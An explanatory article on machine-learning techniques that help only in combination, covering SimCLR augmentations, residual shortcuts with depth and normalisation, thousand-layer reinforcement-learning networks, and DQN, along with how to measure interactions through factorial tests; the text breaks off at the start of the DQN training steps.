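# AI techniques that fail alone and succeed in combination

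## What it means for a technique to fail alone and work in combination

AI researchers improve their systems mostly by adding techniques, such as new ways to prepare the data, arrange the model, or adjust it while it learns. They usually test a technique by comparing the system with and without it. Some techniques add nothing or make the system worse in this test, but prove valuable once a second technique is present.

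Complements are techniques that are worth more together than their separate effects predict. Strict complements are the extreme case, where each technique is useless or harmful without the other but the two are valuable together. Substitutes are worth less together than their separate effects predict, usually because they solve the same problem.

### Cropping and colour distortion in SimCLR

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a method for training a neural network on images without human labels. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the computer repeatedly runs the network on examples, computes a loss (a number that measures how far the output is from the desired one), and adjusts every parameter slightly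 in the direction that lowers the loss.

SimCLR makes two randomly altered copies of each photograph in a batch of 4,096. The network has to match each copy with its twin among the 8,191 other copies. It turns each copy into a list of numbers, and the loss is low when the two lists from one photograph are nearly the same and lists from different photographs are not. This training is meant to teach the network something about what the photographs contain. To check whether it did, Chen and colleagues froze the network, trained a simple classifier on its outputs, and measured how often the classifier correctly named the main object in ImageNet photographs. ImageNet is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with an agreed scoring method, so results from different systems can be compared.

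The classifier's accuracy depends on how the copies differ. Cropping cuts out a random patch and enlarges it. Colour distortion randomly shifts brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and sometimes removes colour altogether. The classifier was right 33.1 percent of the time with cropping alone and 18.8 percent with colour distortion alone. It was right 56.3 percent of the time with cropping followed by colour distortion, and 55.8 percent with the order reversed.

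Chen and colleagues conjecture that cropping alone lets the network match copies by their colours, without learning anything about objects. Two patches from one photograph usually have a similar mix of colours, and a histogram of pixel intensities is enough to tell photographs apart. The training results fit this conjecture, because with a single alteration the network matched the copies almost perfectly but what it learned was poor.

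Colour distortion alone fails for a different reason, which *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) explains mathematically. A whole photograph usually shows several kinds of thing, so changing its colours does little to bring it closer to other photographs of the same class. Once a crop isolates a patch showing one kind of thing, changing the brightness can halve the smallest distance between two different photographs of that class.

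Chen and colleagues tested seven alterations singly and in pairs. In every run they first cropped each photograph to a common size, and they altered only one of the two copies. That restriction lowers the scores, but it let them test the other alterations without a second, independent crop getting in the way. A few of the pairs, in percent correct:

| Pair | First alone | Second alone | Both, in either order |
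|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, colour distortion | 33.1 | 18.8 | 56.3 / 55.8 |
| Cropping, cutout (blanking a patch) | 33.1 | 25.6 | 33.9 / 32.2 |
| Cropping, rotation | 33.1 | 2.6 | 30.2 / 30.0 |
| Colour distortion, random noise | 18.8 | 9.8 | 11.4 / 7.5 |

Combining techniques does not guarantee an improvement. Cutout is the second-best alteration on its own, but it adds almost nothing to cropping, presumably because both work by hiding part of the scene. Adding noise to colour distortion gives worse results than colour distortion alone.

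### Two ways to compute an interaction

How much of the 56.3 percent comes from the combination depends on the baseline, which is the system without the technique under test. Here the baseline would be SimCLR with neither alteration, but the published grid doesn't include that run. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) provides a rough substitute, an untrained network with random parameters that scored 1.4 percent on the same kind of test. The real baseline may be a little higher, though SimCLR scored only 2.6 percent with either rotation or blur alone.

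Against 1.4, cropping gains 31.7 points and colour distortion 17.4, which makes 49.1. The two together gain 54.9. The surplus of 5.8 points is the interaction: the difference between the gain from two techniques together and the gain expected from their separate effects. Write f(0) for the score of the baseline, f(A) and f(B) for the scores with one technique added, and f(AB) for the score with both. On an additive scale the interaction is

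f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(0)

and a positive value means complements. For cropping and colour distortion the value is positive whatever the missing baseline is, since 56.3 already exceeds 33.1 plus 18.8. It is also rather small. Neither alteration is useless alone, so the pair falls well short of strict complements. What made the combination matter in practice was that neither part by itself gave a network worth using.

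The other common measure compares ratios. If A multiplies the score by one factor and B by another, independence would mean that both together multiply it by the product of the two. The interaction on the ratio scale is

f(AB) × f(0) / (f(A) × f(B))

and a value above 1 means complements. The two measures can disagree about the same four numbers. Independence on the additive scale predicts a joint score of f(A) + f(B) − f(0). Independence on the ratio scale predicts f(A) × f(B) / f(0). Subtract one from the other and what remains is

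(f(A) − f(0)) × (f(B) − f(0)) / f(0)

which is positive whenever both techniques help. Between the two predictions there is then a gap, and any joint score that lands in it counts as complements by addition and as substitutes by ratio.

Epidemiologists have known for decades that whether two factors appear to interact can depend on the scale used. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) uses data in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11 percent for people who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, 0.67 percent with asbestos alone, 0.95 percent with smoking alone and 4.5 percent with both. The combined risk is 2.99 percentage points higher than it would be if the separate effects simply added, but the joint risk ratio is only 0.78 times the product of the two separate risk ratios. VanderWeele and Knol also point out that when both factors have any effect, there must be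 an interaction on at least one of the two scales, so reporting "an interaction" without naming the scale is not very informative.

SimCLR falls into the same gap, and shows how absurd a prediction on the wrong scale can be. From a baseline of 1.4 percent, cropping multiplies accuracy by about 24 and colour distortion by about 13, which predicts a combined accuracy of 444 percent. The pair fall far short of that, which makes them look like substitutes. Counting wrong answers instead reverses the conclusion again. Cropping leaves 68 percent of the baseline's errors and colour distortion leaves 82 percent, so if their effects were independent, the pair would get 55.1 percent of the photographs wrong. They actually got 43.7 percent wrong.

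The choice of scale depends on what the number is for. VanderWeele and Knol favour the additive scale for deciding where a limited supply of treatment does most good, because it shows how many people benefit. Ratios suit quantities that naturally multiply, and the main one in AI is computation. If one method halves the computation needed to reach a given performance and an unrelated method cuts it to a third, we would expect the two together to cut it to a sixth. A method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it reduces the computation needed, which is 2 for the first method and 3 for the second.

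This problem does not arise for strict complements, where A alone does nothing or does harm but A added to B helps. The score rises from f(B) to f(AB) but does not rise from f(0) to f(A), so no rescaling that keeps better scores above worse ones can make the two changes equal. In *Interpretation of interaction*, Berrington de González and Cox (2007) likewise distinguish interactions that a suitable change of scale can remove from those in which an effect reverses direction, which no change of scale can remove. Their example is a hormone therapy that was associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight and a lower risk in obese women.

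Strong colour distortion helps SimCLR but slightly harms training on labelled photographs. Raising the distortion from one-eighth to full strength increased the SimCLR network's accuracy from 59.6 to 63.2 percent, but lowered that of a network trained on labelled photographs from 77.0 to 75.7 percent. Longer training recovers about half a point of that loss. Even so, someone who had tried strong colour distortion only with labelled training would have had good reason to drop it.

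### What one-at-a-time tests miss

Most papers in the field run an ablation instead of testing every combination of techniques. The computer scientist Allen Newell brought the word to technical systems, where it meant removing a component and measuring the effect on performance. According to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025), deep learning researchers now use the term for a wide range of experiments meant to show an improvement. An ablation is usually a leave-one-out test, in which researchers remove one technique from the finished system and record the drop in performance. In an add-one test, they add one technique alone to the baseline. A factorial test covers every combination of including or leaving out each technique, which takes four runs for two techniques.

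Leave-one-out and add-one tests answer different questions, and for complements both mislead about the total, in opposite directions. Take the ratio scale. Removing A from the finished system shows a gain of f(AB)/f(B) for A. Removing B shows f(AB)/f(A) for B. Anyone who multiplies the two to estimate what the pair contributed gets

f(AB)² / (f(A) × f(B))

whereas the true joint gain is f(AB)/f(0). Dividing the estimate by the truth leaves f(AB) × f(0) / (f(A) × f(B)), which is the interaction on the ratio scale. So the leave-one-out estimate is too high exactly when A and B are complements on that scale, and too high by exactly the size of their interaction. The reason is simple enough: the part of the gain that needs both techniques disappears whichever one is removed, and so it enters the account twice.

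An invented example shows the size of the error. The baseline scores 1, and the system scores 1.1 with A alone, 1.0 with B alone, and 3 with both.

| | Calculation | Estimated joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| Add-one tests | 1.1 × 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Leave-one-out tests | (3 / 1.0) × (3 / 1.1) | about 8.2 |
| Factorial test | 3 / 1 | 3 |

A researcher who saw only the add-one results would discard both ideas. One who saw only the leave-one-out results would credit A with a factor of 3 and B with a factor of 2.7, and could easily conclude that they were two large, separate improvements.

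With two techniques, the two estimates are off by the same factor in opposite directions, so their geometric mean gives the true value. Here, 1.1 times 8.2 is about 9, whose square root is 3. This also holds for more techniques, provided they interact only in pairs. A gain that needs three techniques at once is counted three times in the leave-one-out estimate and not at all in the add-one estimate, so the geometric mean is no longer correct.

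Leave-one-out tests make the opposite error with substitutes. When two techniques do the same job, each can look dispensable even though removing both would lower the score. Adding cutout to cropping raises SimCLR's score only from 33.1 to 33.9, so a leave-one-out test on that pair would make cutout look nearly worthless, though it scores 25.6 alone.

Adding techniques one after another reveals little about what each contributes. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for student researchers, lists this as a standard design, which credits each gain to the technique just added. The credit therefore depends on the order in which techniques are added. In an invented example, adding A and then B credits A with a tenth and B with nearly everything, while adding B and then A credits B with nothing and A with a factor of 3. Krishnamachari says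 that varying one factor at a time cannot reveal an advantage that depends on two factors together.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, similarly complain that if two components help only when combined, neither adding nor removing components one at a time reveals this. That is slightly overstated, because removing one component does reveal a loss, but it doesn't show that the lost benefit required both components.

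Researchers usually leave out some combinations because testing them all takes too much computation, which is a fair reason. The number of runs doubles with each technique, from 4 for two techniques to 16 for four and 1,024 for ten. Ho and colleagues had four add-ons for a coding agent that writes input files for scientific simulators, and to save computation they began with a well-chosen half of the sixteen combinations. Such a half gives a clean estimate of each add-on's average effect, and it showed that the search tool lowered scores by 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1. But every combination in that half contains none, two or all four of the add-ons, so no add-on ran alone. The design also cannot show that a particular pair are complements, because the interaction between any two add-ons is mixed up with the interaction between the other two.

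Another compromise is to test each component alone and also test the full set without it. *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (2026) studies six kinds of background information that a language model might use in proposing theorems. It tests all six together, the full set with each one removed, and each one alone, covering 13 of the 64 possible combinations. If a component does nothing alone but removing it hurts the full set, it may work only in combination, though these tests don't identify which of the other five it needs.

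### What would count as evidence

Showing that two techniques, A and B, fail alone and work together requires at least four runs on the same benchmark with the same resources: neither technique, only A, only B, and both. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026) describes a design of this kind for three techniques in a recommendation system. The design trains each of the eight combinations separately on an equal budget, then computes the additive interaction between two of the techniques, once with the third present and once without it.

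The four runs also need repeating, because training involves chance and an interaction is harder to measure than a simple gain. If each score has an independent random error of the same size, the difference between two scores has an error 1.4 times as large, and the interaction, which is calculated from four scores, has an error twice as large. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a simple difference therefore takes twice as many repeats of each run. The same problem arises in medicine. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, note that trials of two treatments at once are often too small to detect an interaction, and cite a review of 44 such trials in which only 18 percent had the main aim of looking for one. Krishnamachari suggests ten repeats as a practical minimum. Chen and colleagues report a single score for each of their pairs, which is ample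 evidence for a jump from 33 to 56 but weaker evidence for a surplus of 5.8 points.

Even a solid result holds only for the system it was tested in. Grill and colleagues compared SimCLR with their own method, BYOL, in which one network learns to predict another's output and never has to tell different photographs apart. Adding colour distortion to cropping raised SimCLR's accuracy from 40.3 to 64.2 percent, but BYOL's only from 59.4 to 70.7. They suspect that BYOL depends less on colour distortion because it doesn't compare different photographs.

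In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) got state-of-the-art results from cropping alone, using a later system called DINOv2 and enough training data. They warn that limits on computing power can change the conclusion of an experiment. The finding that cropping needs colour distortion was correct for SimCLR as Chen and colleagues trained it, but it is not a general law about images.

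Tuning is the requirement that researchers most easily neglect. Every system has settings, such as how far each training step moves the parameters, and the best values usually change when researchers add or remove a technique. Researchers tend to tune the system they intend to publish. If they then remove B without changing the settings, A alone runs with settings chosen for A and B together, and its score suffers for reasons unrelated to B's absence.

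If A alone reached 2.9 instead of 1.1 in the invented example when given its own settings, the interaction on the ratio scale would fall from 2.7 to 1.03. That would mean A works alone and had failed earlier because it was run with poor settings.

When a technique disappoints at first and years later appears in a successful system, it may have needed a complementary technique. It might also have worked alone from the start if researchers had given it more attention or chosen a better value for one setting. Researchers can distinguish these cases by testing the technique alone, tuned as carefully as the combination, but they have little reason to run that test once the combination works.

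## Very deep networks and shortcut connections

Depth and shortcut connections are nearly strict complements. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" reports results for all four combinations of shallower and deeper networks, with and without shortcuts. A neural network computes in steps called layers, and its depth is the number of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using its parameters, applies a simple fixed function (the activation function) and passes the result to the next layer. By 2015 the leading ImageNet classifiers had between 16 and 30 layers. Depth had clearly helped up to that point, so researchers wanted to add more.

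### The degradation problem

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* that beyond a certain depth, extra layers made ordinary networks worse. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, a 56-layer network made more mistakes than a 20-layer one, and a 110-layer network got more than 60 percent of the photographs wrong.

The deeper network had a higher error on its training examples as well as on new ones, so overfitting, the usual explanation, does not account for the result. An overfitted network memorises its training examples, so it has a low error on them but does badly on new ones.

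This is puzzling, because a trained 20-layer network would give the same answers with 36 added layers that pass on their input unchanged. So a 56-layer network at least as good as the 20-layer one exists, but training failed to find one. Kaiming He and colleagues call this the degradation problem.

Kaiming He and his colleagues checked two explanations. Training sends an error signal (the gradient) backwards through the layers to work out how to change each parameter, and in a deep network this signal can shrink to almost nothing. They measured it in their plain networks and found that it had not. The other explanation was too little training, but training for three times as many steps did not solve the problem. They conjectured that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, and left the reason for later work.

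### What a shortcut changes

Their remedy was the residual block. Write h for the list of numbers entering a group of two or three layers, and F(h) for what those layers compute. A plain network passes on F(h). A residual network passes on

h + F(h)

The shortcut connection is the path that carries h around the layers and adds it to their output. It has no parameters and requires almost no computation.

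If a block should leave its input unchanged, a residual block only has to bring F to zero, which training can do by shrinking its parameters. A plain block would have to set its parameters so that several layers, with activation functions between them, exactly reproduce their input. Useful blocks do change their input, but He and colleagues expected the changes to be small. Consistent with this, they found that layers generally had smaller outputs in residual networks than in plain ones, and that deeper residual networks had smaller outputs than shallower ones.

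The shortcut also affects the error signal. Suppose for simplicity that h is a single number. Each plain block multiplies the signal by the slope of F, and each residual block multiplies it by one plus that slope. If every slope is 0.5, fifty plain blocks shrink the signal to about a quadrillionth of its size, and fifty residual blocks enlarge it more than 600 million times, which is just as bad. But if every slope is 0.01, fifty residual blocks multiply the signal by only 1.6, so a shortcut keeps the signal at a workable size only if F is small.

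### Four networks on ImageNet

He and colleagues trained networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, each with and without shortcuts. Adding the shortcuts left the number of parameters unchanged. The percentage of photographs that each network misclassified was:

| | Without shortcuts | With shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94 | 27.88 |
| 34 layers | 28.54 | 25.03 |

The baseline is the plain 18-layer network. Shortcuts alone lowered its error by 0.06 points, and depth alone raised it by 0.60. If these effects were additive, the network with both would have an error of 28.48 percent. Its actual error was 25.03 percent, so the interaction is 3.45 points. This is larger than the joint gain of 2.91 points over the baseline because it also includes offsetting the harm that depth did alone. Adding shortcuts reverses the effect of depth from harmful to helpful, so no change in the scale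 used to measure error can remove the interaction.

Leave-one-out tests would have counted the gain from combining shortcuts and extra layers twice. Removing the shortcuts from the 34-layer network lowers accuracy by 3.51 points, and removing the extra layers lowers it by 2.85. Together these add up to 6.36 points, more than double the true gain.

The 0.06-point difference that shortcuts made to the 18-layer network's error rate is indistinguishable from zero, because with 50,000 test photographs an error rate near 28 percent has a sampling error of about 0.2 points. The harm from depth is only three times that sampling error, and He and colleagues give one figure per network. But the deeper plain network also had higher training error throughout training, and plain networks behaved the same way on CIFAR-10. Shortcuts did make the 18-layer network learn faster early on, but a researcher who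 tested them only at that depth would have found this small benefit and no gain in accuracy.

With shortcuts, He and colleagues could keep adding layers. Error fell to 22.85 percent at 50 layers, 21.75 at 101 and 21.43 at 152, and a combination of six such networks won the 2015 ImageNet competition. On CIFAR-10 they went up to 1,202 layers. That network got almost every training example right but misclassified 7.93 percent of the test photographs, against 6.43 percent for a 110-layer network. This time they blamed overfitting, since the network had 19.4 million parameters and the dataset was small.

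Shortcuts sometimes reduce the harm from extra layers without removing it. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) compares simplified networks of 32 and 44 layers, with ten repeats of each. The 12 extra layers raised the training loss from 0.13 to 0.46 without shortcuts, and from 0.055 to 0.083 with them. Shortcuts therefore lowered the loss at both depths, but the deeper network still did worse.

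### Normalisation, the third ingredient

All four ImageNet networks used batch normalisation. This technique takes each number a layer computes, subtracts its average over the current batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation, which keeps the numbers on a similar scale throughout the network. Because every network used it, the factorial test could not show whether depth and shortcuts depended on it.

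De and Smith (2020) report in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* that shortcuts on their own only roughly double the depth at which training still works. They trace this to the start of training, when the parameters are random. Each block adds its input h, carried by the shortcut, to F(h), the output of its layers. Because h and F(h) are unrelated at this stage, their variances, which measure how widely numbers spread around their average, also add. Without normalisation, F(h) has the same variance as h, so every block doubles the total, which grows by a factor of about 10³⁰ after 100 blocks. The random output of F also counts for as much as the shortcut in each block.

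With normalisation inside F, the variance of F(h) stays near 1 however large h becomes. The total variance then grows by about 1 per block, and F supplies only 1/(ℓ + 1) of it in block ℓ, or 1 percent in the 99th block. Most blocks of a deep network therefore begin close to the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Training starts near the kind of network that He and colleagues had constructed in their argument, which training had failed to reach in plain networks.

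De and Smith tested this by removing batch normalisation and putting a single adjustable multiplier on the output of each F. A multiplier that starts at 1 changes nothing at first, whereas one that starts at 0 makes every block exactly the identity. They also tried dividing each block's output by √2, which stops the variance from growing but leaves F and the shortcut with equal weight. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent:

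| Layers | Batch normalisation | Multiplier from 1 | Division by √2 | Multiplier from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 93.5 | 93.0 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| 100 | 94.7 | failed | 88.9 | 94.2 |
| 1,000 | 94.6 | failed | failed | 94.3 |

"Failed" means that accuracy stayed at its starting value at every learning rate (the size of each training step) they tried. They tuned the learning rate separately for every entry, so the failures do not come from settings chosen for a different network.

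Removing normalisation lowers the score by half a point at 16 layers and stops the network from learning at 100. Dividing by √2 keeps the numbers from exploding but still fails at 1,000 layers, so preventing explosion is not enough. In a deep network, the residual branch F must start small relative to the shortcut, and a one-line code change achieves this nearly as well as normalisation.

The multiplier doesn't replace everything normalisation does. On ImageNet, with 256 photographs per training step, a version of the multiplier scored 74.9 percent and batch normalisation scored 75.0. With 4,096 per step, the multiplier's score fell to 70.8, while batch normalisation scored 74.9.

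Transformers, the networks behind current language models, mostly use layer normalisation or a close relative, which rescales the numbers within each example independently of the rest of the batch. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids averages altogether by replacing each normalisation layer with the function tanh(αx), an S-shaped curve whose output lies between −1 and 1. The resulting transformers matched or beat the normalised versions on images and language, mostly without new tuning. A bounded input to F should also keep F small relative to a growing shortcut, much as De and Smith describe. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports that a related curve, found by a large search, outperforms both layer normalisation and tanh in tasks from image generation to DNA modelling.

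The right depth still depends on the task. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) tests models based on attention, the transformer's mechanism for combining information from different positions in its input. On a task that mainly required finding the right positions, a one-layer model succeeded reliably, while models with 8 or 12 layers had not solved it after 10,000 training steps. On a task that required applying rules repeatedly, one layer was not enough, and every increase in depth helped.

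### A thousand layers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by acting in an environment and adjusting to the results. Ten years after residual networks, most work on agents that do not learn from images still used networks of two to five layers. Researchers had already tried shortcut connections there and found that wider layers helped but adding layers gained little or did harm, so they kept their networks at four layers.

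In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) got very deep networks to work by combining shortcuts with layer normalisation, the smooth activation function Swish, a fast simulator and a contrastive training objective. Their agents control a simulated robot arm, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid, and have to reach a goal set at the start of each attempt. The agents get no demonstrations and no reward for getting closer. The score is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spends near the goal.

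The contrastive objective resembles SimCLR's, but uses moments from recordings of the robot's own attempts in place of altered photographs. The network gets the robot's situation and action at one moment, and has to identify which of several hundred situations came later in the same attempt. The others come from different attempts. One part of the network, an encoder, turns the situation and action into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each candidate future. The loss is low when the true future's list is close to the first one and the rest are far from it.

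After this training, the distance between two lists indicates how likely an action is to lead to a goal. The two encoders form the critic, and a separate network, the actor, learns to choose actions that bring the lists close together. Every recording contains usable examples, even if the agent never reached the goal it was given, because it always reached some state. The simulator runs 512 copies of the environment at once, and each training run used 100 to 400 million time steps.

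Scores for six of the ten tasks:

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8 |
| Arm, easy pushing task | 308 | 762 | 2.5 |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 12.6 | 649 | 52 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 | about 1,000 |

Wang and colleagues summarise the gains as 2 to 50 times, but the ratios depend heavily on how close to zero the shallow network scored. The largest ratio came from a humanoid whose time at its goal rose from almost none to 6 percent, while the humanoid on open ground went from 1 percent of its time at the goal to 65 percent.

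Performance often jumped at particular depths. In the ant's big maze, the jump came at 8 layers. On open ground, a humanoid with a 4-layer network fell or threw itself towards the goal, and it didn't walk there upright until the network had 16 layers. In the U-shaped maze, the score jumped at 64 layers, so a test that stopped at 32 would have missed most of the benefit. At 256 layers, some humanoids learned to vault the wall. Scores in that maze continued to rise up to 1,024 layers, although Wang and colleagues kept the actor at 512 because it became unstable at 1,024.

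The number of parameters doesn't explain the gains. An 8-layer network with 256 units per layer beat 4-layer networks with up to 2,048 units per layer in all three environments tested. The widest 4-layer network had about 35 million parameters, whereas even a 32-layer network with 256 units per layer has only about 2 million.

A more serious concern is that the deep networks used more computation. The deep and shallow networks trained for the same number of simulated time steps, but on open ground the 64-layer humanoid took 11 hours to train and the 4-layer one took 1.5. The comparison therefore measures how much an agent learns from a given amount of experience. In a test with equal computation, the shallow network would train about seven times as long. The 64-layer agents passed the final score of SAC, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm with a small network, in less time on seven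 of the ten tasks, but they never beat SAC in the two humanoid mazes.

### What depth depended on

Wang and colleagues also added layers to SAC and to TD3, another standard algorithm. Both use temporal-difference training, in which a network learns to match targets built partly from its own predictions. Neither improved beyond four layers, and some versions got worse. Agents that learn by imitating their own past attempts mostly didn't improve with depth either, but one of them did on the easy pushing task.

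Wang and colleagues suspect that the contrastive objective suits deep networks because it is a classification problem, in which the network picks the right answer from a list instead of estimating a quantity. Contrastive learning also differs from SAC and TD3 in other ways, so this comparison shows that the choice of algorithm matters, but not why.

Removing layer normalisation also made performance much worse, and replacing Swish with the more common ReLU activation function limited the gains from depth. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar dependence on layer normalisation in an encoder that learns by predicting how its environment will change. Without it, the encoder's outputs collapsed into a narrow range of patterns and training failed; adding it eliminated the collapse.

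Wang and colleagues conclude that shortcuts, layer normalisation and Swish are "jointly essential". They base this on leave-one-out tests, which don't show which of the three depends on which. Testing every combination of just depth, shortcuts, normalisation, Swish and the choice of objective, with two settings for each, would take 32 configurations.

Batch size interacted more clearly with depth. Using more examples in each training step made little difference to a 4-layer network controlling a humanoid, in line with earlier reports that large batches do not help reinforcement learning, but it became useful as the network got deeper. The earlier reports may have been correct only for small networks like the ones they covered.

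A further experiment separated two ways a deeper network could help, by learning more from the same data or by exploring better and so collecting better data. Wang and colleagues had one agent, the collector, act in the environment and record everything. A deep network and a shallow one then learned from those recordings without acting themselves. When the collector was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one in all three environments. When the collector had only 4 layers, both learners did about equally badly, because the data covered too little of the environment for the deep learner's extra capacity to help.

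Depth helped little in offline training, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. Going from 4 to 64 layers sharply lowered scores on two of three tasks and slightly raised them on the third. An offline agent cannot explore, so it loses one of the two benefits of depth. This only partly explains the result, because the deep learner in the collector experiment did not explore either and still beat the shallow one when the data were good. The difference may be that its data came from a collector that kept improving during training, but Wang and colleagues leave offline training as an open problem.

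### Extensions in 2026

Depth can also help when the objective isn't contrastive. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard et al., 2026) trained a critic to predict the time step at which the agent will reach its goal. This is still classification, with time steps as the classes, but it involves no comparison with other attempts. With 32 layers, the method clearly outscored the 64-layer contrastive agents on 7 of 12 tasks. This gives some support to the idea that classification is what matters.

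In their humanoid experiment, the apparent benefit of depth also depended on the measure and the objective. As depth rose from 4 to 32 layers, the share of attempts in which the humanoid reached the goal rose from under 40 percent to 100 percent. Its time at the goal stayed near zero at every depth, because it lunged at the target and fell over. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues then changed the objective so that reaching the goal meant staying there for 32 consecutive steps. With this objective, time at the goal rose with depth, to nearly 600 steps out of 1,000.

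*Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, 2026) kept the contrastive objective but gave the critic a short sequence of actions instead of a single one. This roughly doubled average time at the goal in standard-sized networks, and they report that the benefit compounds with that of depth. Unlike depth, action sequences also helped offline, raising success on manipulation tasks by 32 percent.

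Other results suggest that the 64 layers partly made up for weaknesses elsewhere in the system. *ANCRe* (2026) describes a method that learns where a network's shortcuts should run instead of placing them at regular intervals. On four of Wang and colleagues' tasks, a 16-layer network with learned shortcuts matched or beat a 64-layer network with ordinary ones.

*ChronoSRL* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) compared the contrastive method, the version with action sequences and the survival method at seven depths from 1 to 64 layers, with four repeats of each. It also tested its own method, which builds on the survival method. This method represents situations as lists of numbers and trains the distance between two lists to match the time needed to get from one situation to the other. In all four ant mazes, it learned faster with a 4-layer critic than the other methods did at any depth. Its 4-layer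 runs took 1.8 hours, while the others took 8 to 9 hours at 64 layers.

In those mazes, depth and a better training method look more like substitutes. The test put the deepest networks at some disadvantage, because Bohlinger and Peters allowed 100 million time steps per run and Wang and colleagues had used two to four times as many in the hardest mazes. The new method and the survival method both failed on the arm tasks, where the contrastive methods worked, although Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues had reported near-perfect scores for the survival method on the easy pushing task. With the humanoid, the new method needed eight layers to learn faster than its rivals, and using 64 still clearly helped only in the U-shaped maze.

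## Q-learning with neural networks, replay and target networks

Experience replay and target networks made it practical to train neural networks by Q-learning, a widely used form of temporal-difference training. In a factorial test on five video games, each technique helped in every game even without the other, so they are not strict complements. Whether they are complements at all depends on the scale. Researchers have since found replacements for both.

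### The Q-learning update

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward, which may be zero. It tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, but a reward k steps in the future is multiplied by γᵏ. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, often 0.99.

Write Q(s, a) for the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible afterwards. An agent that knew these values would only have to choose the action with the highest one. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates them from experience. When action a in state s brings reward r and leads to state s′, the agent changes its estimate:

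Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all actions a′ in the new state s′. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. Suppose the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1, and the best action in the new state has an estimated value of 6. With γ at 0.99 the target is 6.94, and with α at 0.1 the estimate rises to 5.194.

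Brunskill (2022) notes in *Lecture 6*, from a Stanford course, that the agent's estimates converge on the correct values if it keeps a separate table entry for every state and action. A video game has too many possible screens for a table, but a neural network can instead take the screen as input and estimate the value of each action. However, moving one estimate towards its target also changes the estimates for other screens.

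Gerald Tesauro's 1992 backgammon program TD-Gammon combined a neural network with temporal-difference training and reached the level of the best human players. According to Parr's 2025 Duke University lecture *DQN and Atari Games*, many researchers spent the next 20 years trying to repeat this success in other domains. They often got bad play or parameters that grew to infinity, and the field largely retreated to linear functions of carefully chosen features.

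### Why the estimates can diverge

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) traces the instability partly to the data. Consecutive screens are nearly alike, so the network trains on long runs of similar examples. The data also shift as the agent learns. If moving left currently looks best, most new examples come from the left of the screen. The targets add to the instability because they depend on the network being trained. An update that raises the estimated value of one screen usually raises that of the next, so the target rises as the estimate approaches it.

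van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, illustrate this with an example from 1997. State 1 leads to state 2, and every reward is zero. The agent has a single parameter, w, and estimates the value of state 1 as w and that of state 2 as 2w. The correct answer is w = 0. If the agent updates only state 1, its target is γ × 2w, so each update adds α(2γ − 1)w to w. With γ at 0.99 and α at 0.1, this multiplies w by 1.098 each time. After 100 updates, w is more than 11,000 times its original size.

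This takes three ingredients:

- **Function approximation:** the states share parameters, so raising the value of state 1 also raises that of state 2.
- **Bootstrapping:** the agent computes its target from its own estimates instead of waiting for the rewards that follow.
- **Off-policy learning:** the data do not match the behaviour whose value the agent is estimating. In the example, on-policy data would include several updates of state 2 for each update of state 1, and these would pull w back to zero.

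Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named this combination the deadly triad. Q-learning is always off-policy, because it estimates the value of the best play while the agent sometimes acts at random to explore.

*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) shows that a nonlinear function can make temporal-difference training unstable even without off-policy data. So the claim in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) that any two of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy training are safe together is too simple for neural networks. The survey also explains TD-Gammon's success by its on-policy training, which is too simple for the same reason.

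### Replay and the target network, step by step

Mnih and colleagues called their agent a deep Q-network, or DQN. Its input is the last four screens of an Atari game, and it outputs a value for each available joystick action. Training repeats five steps:

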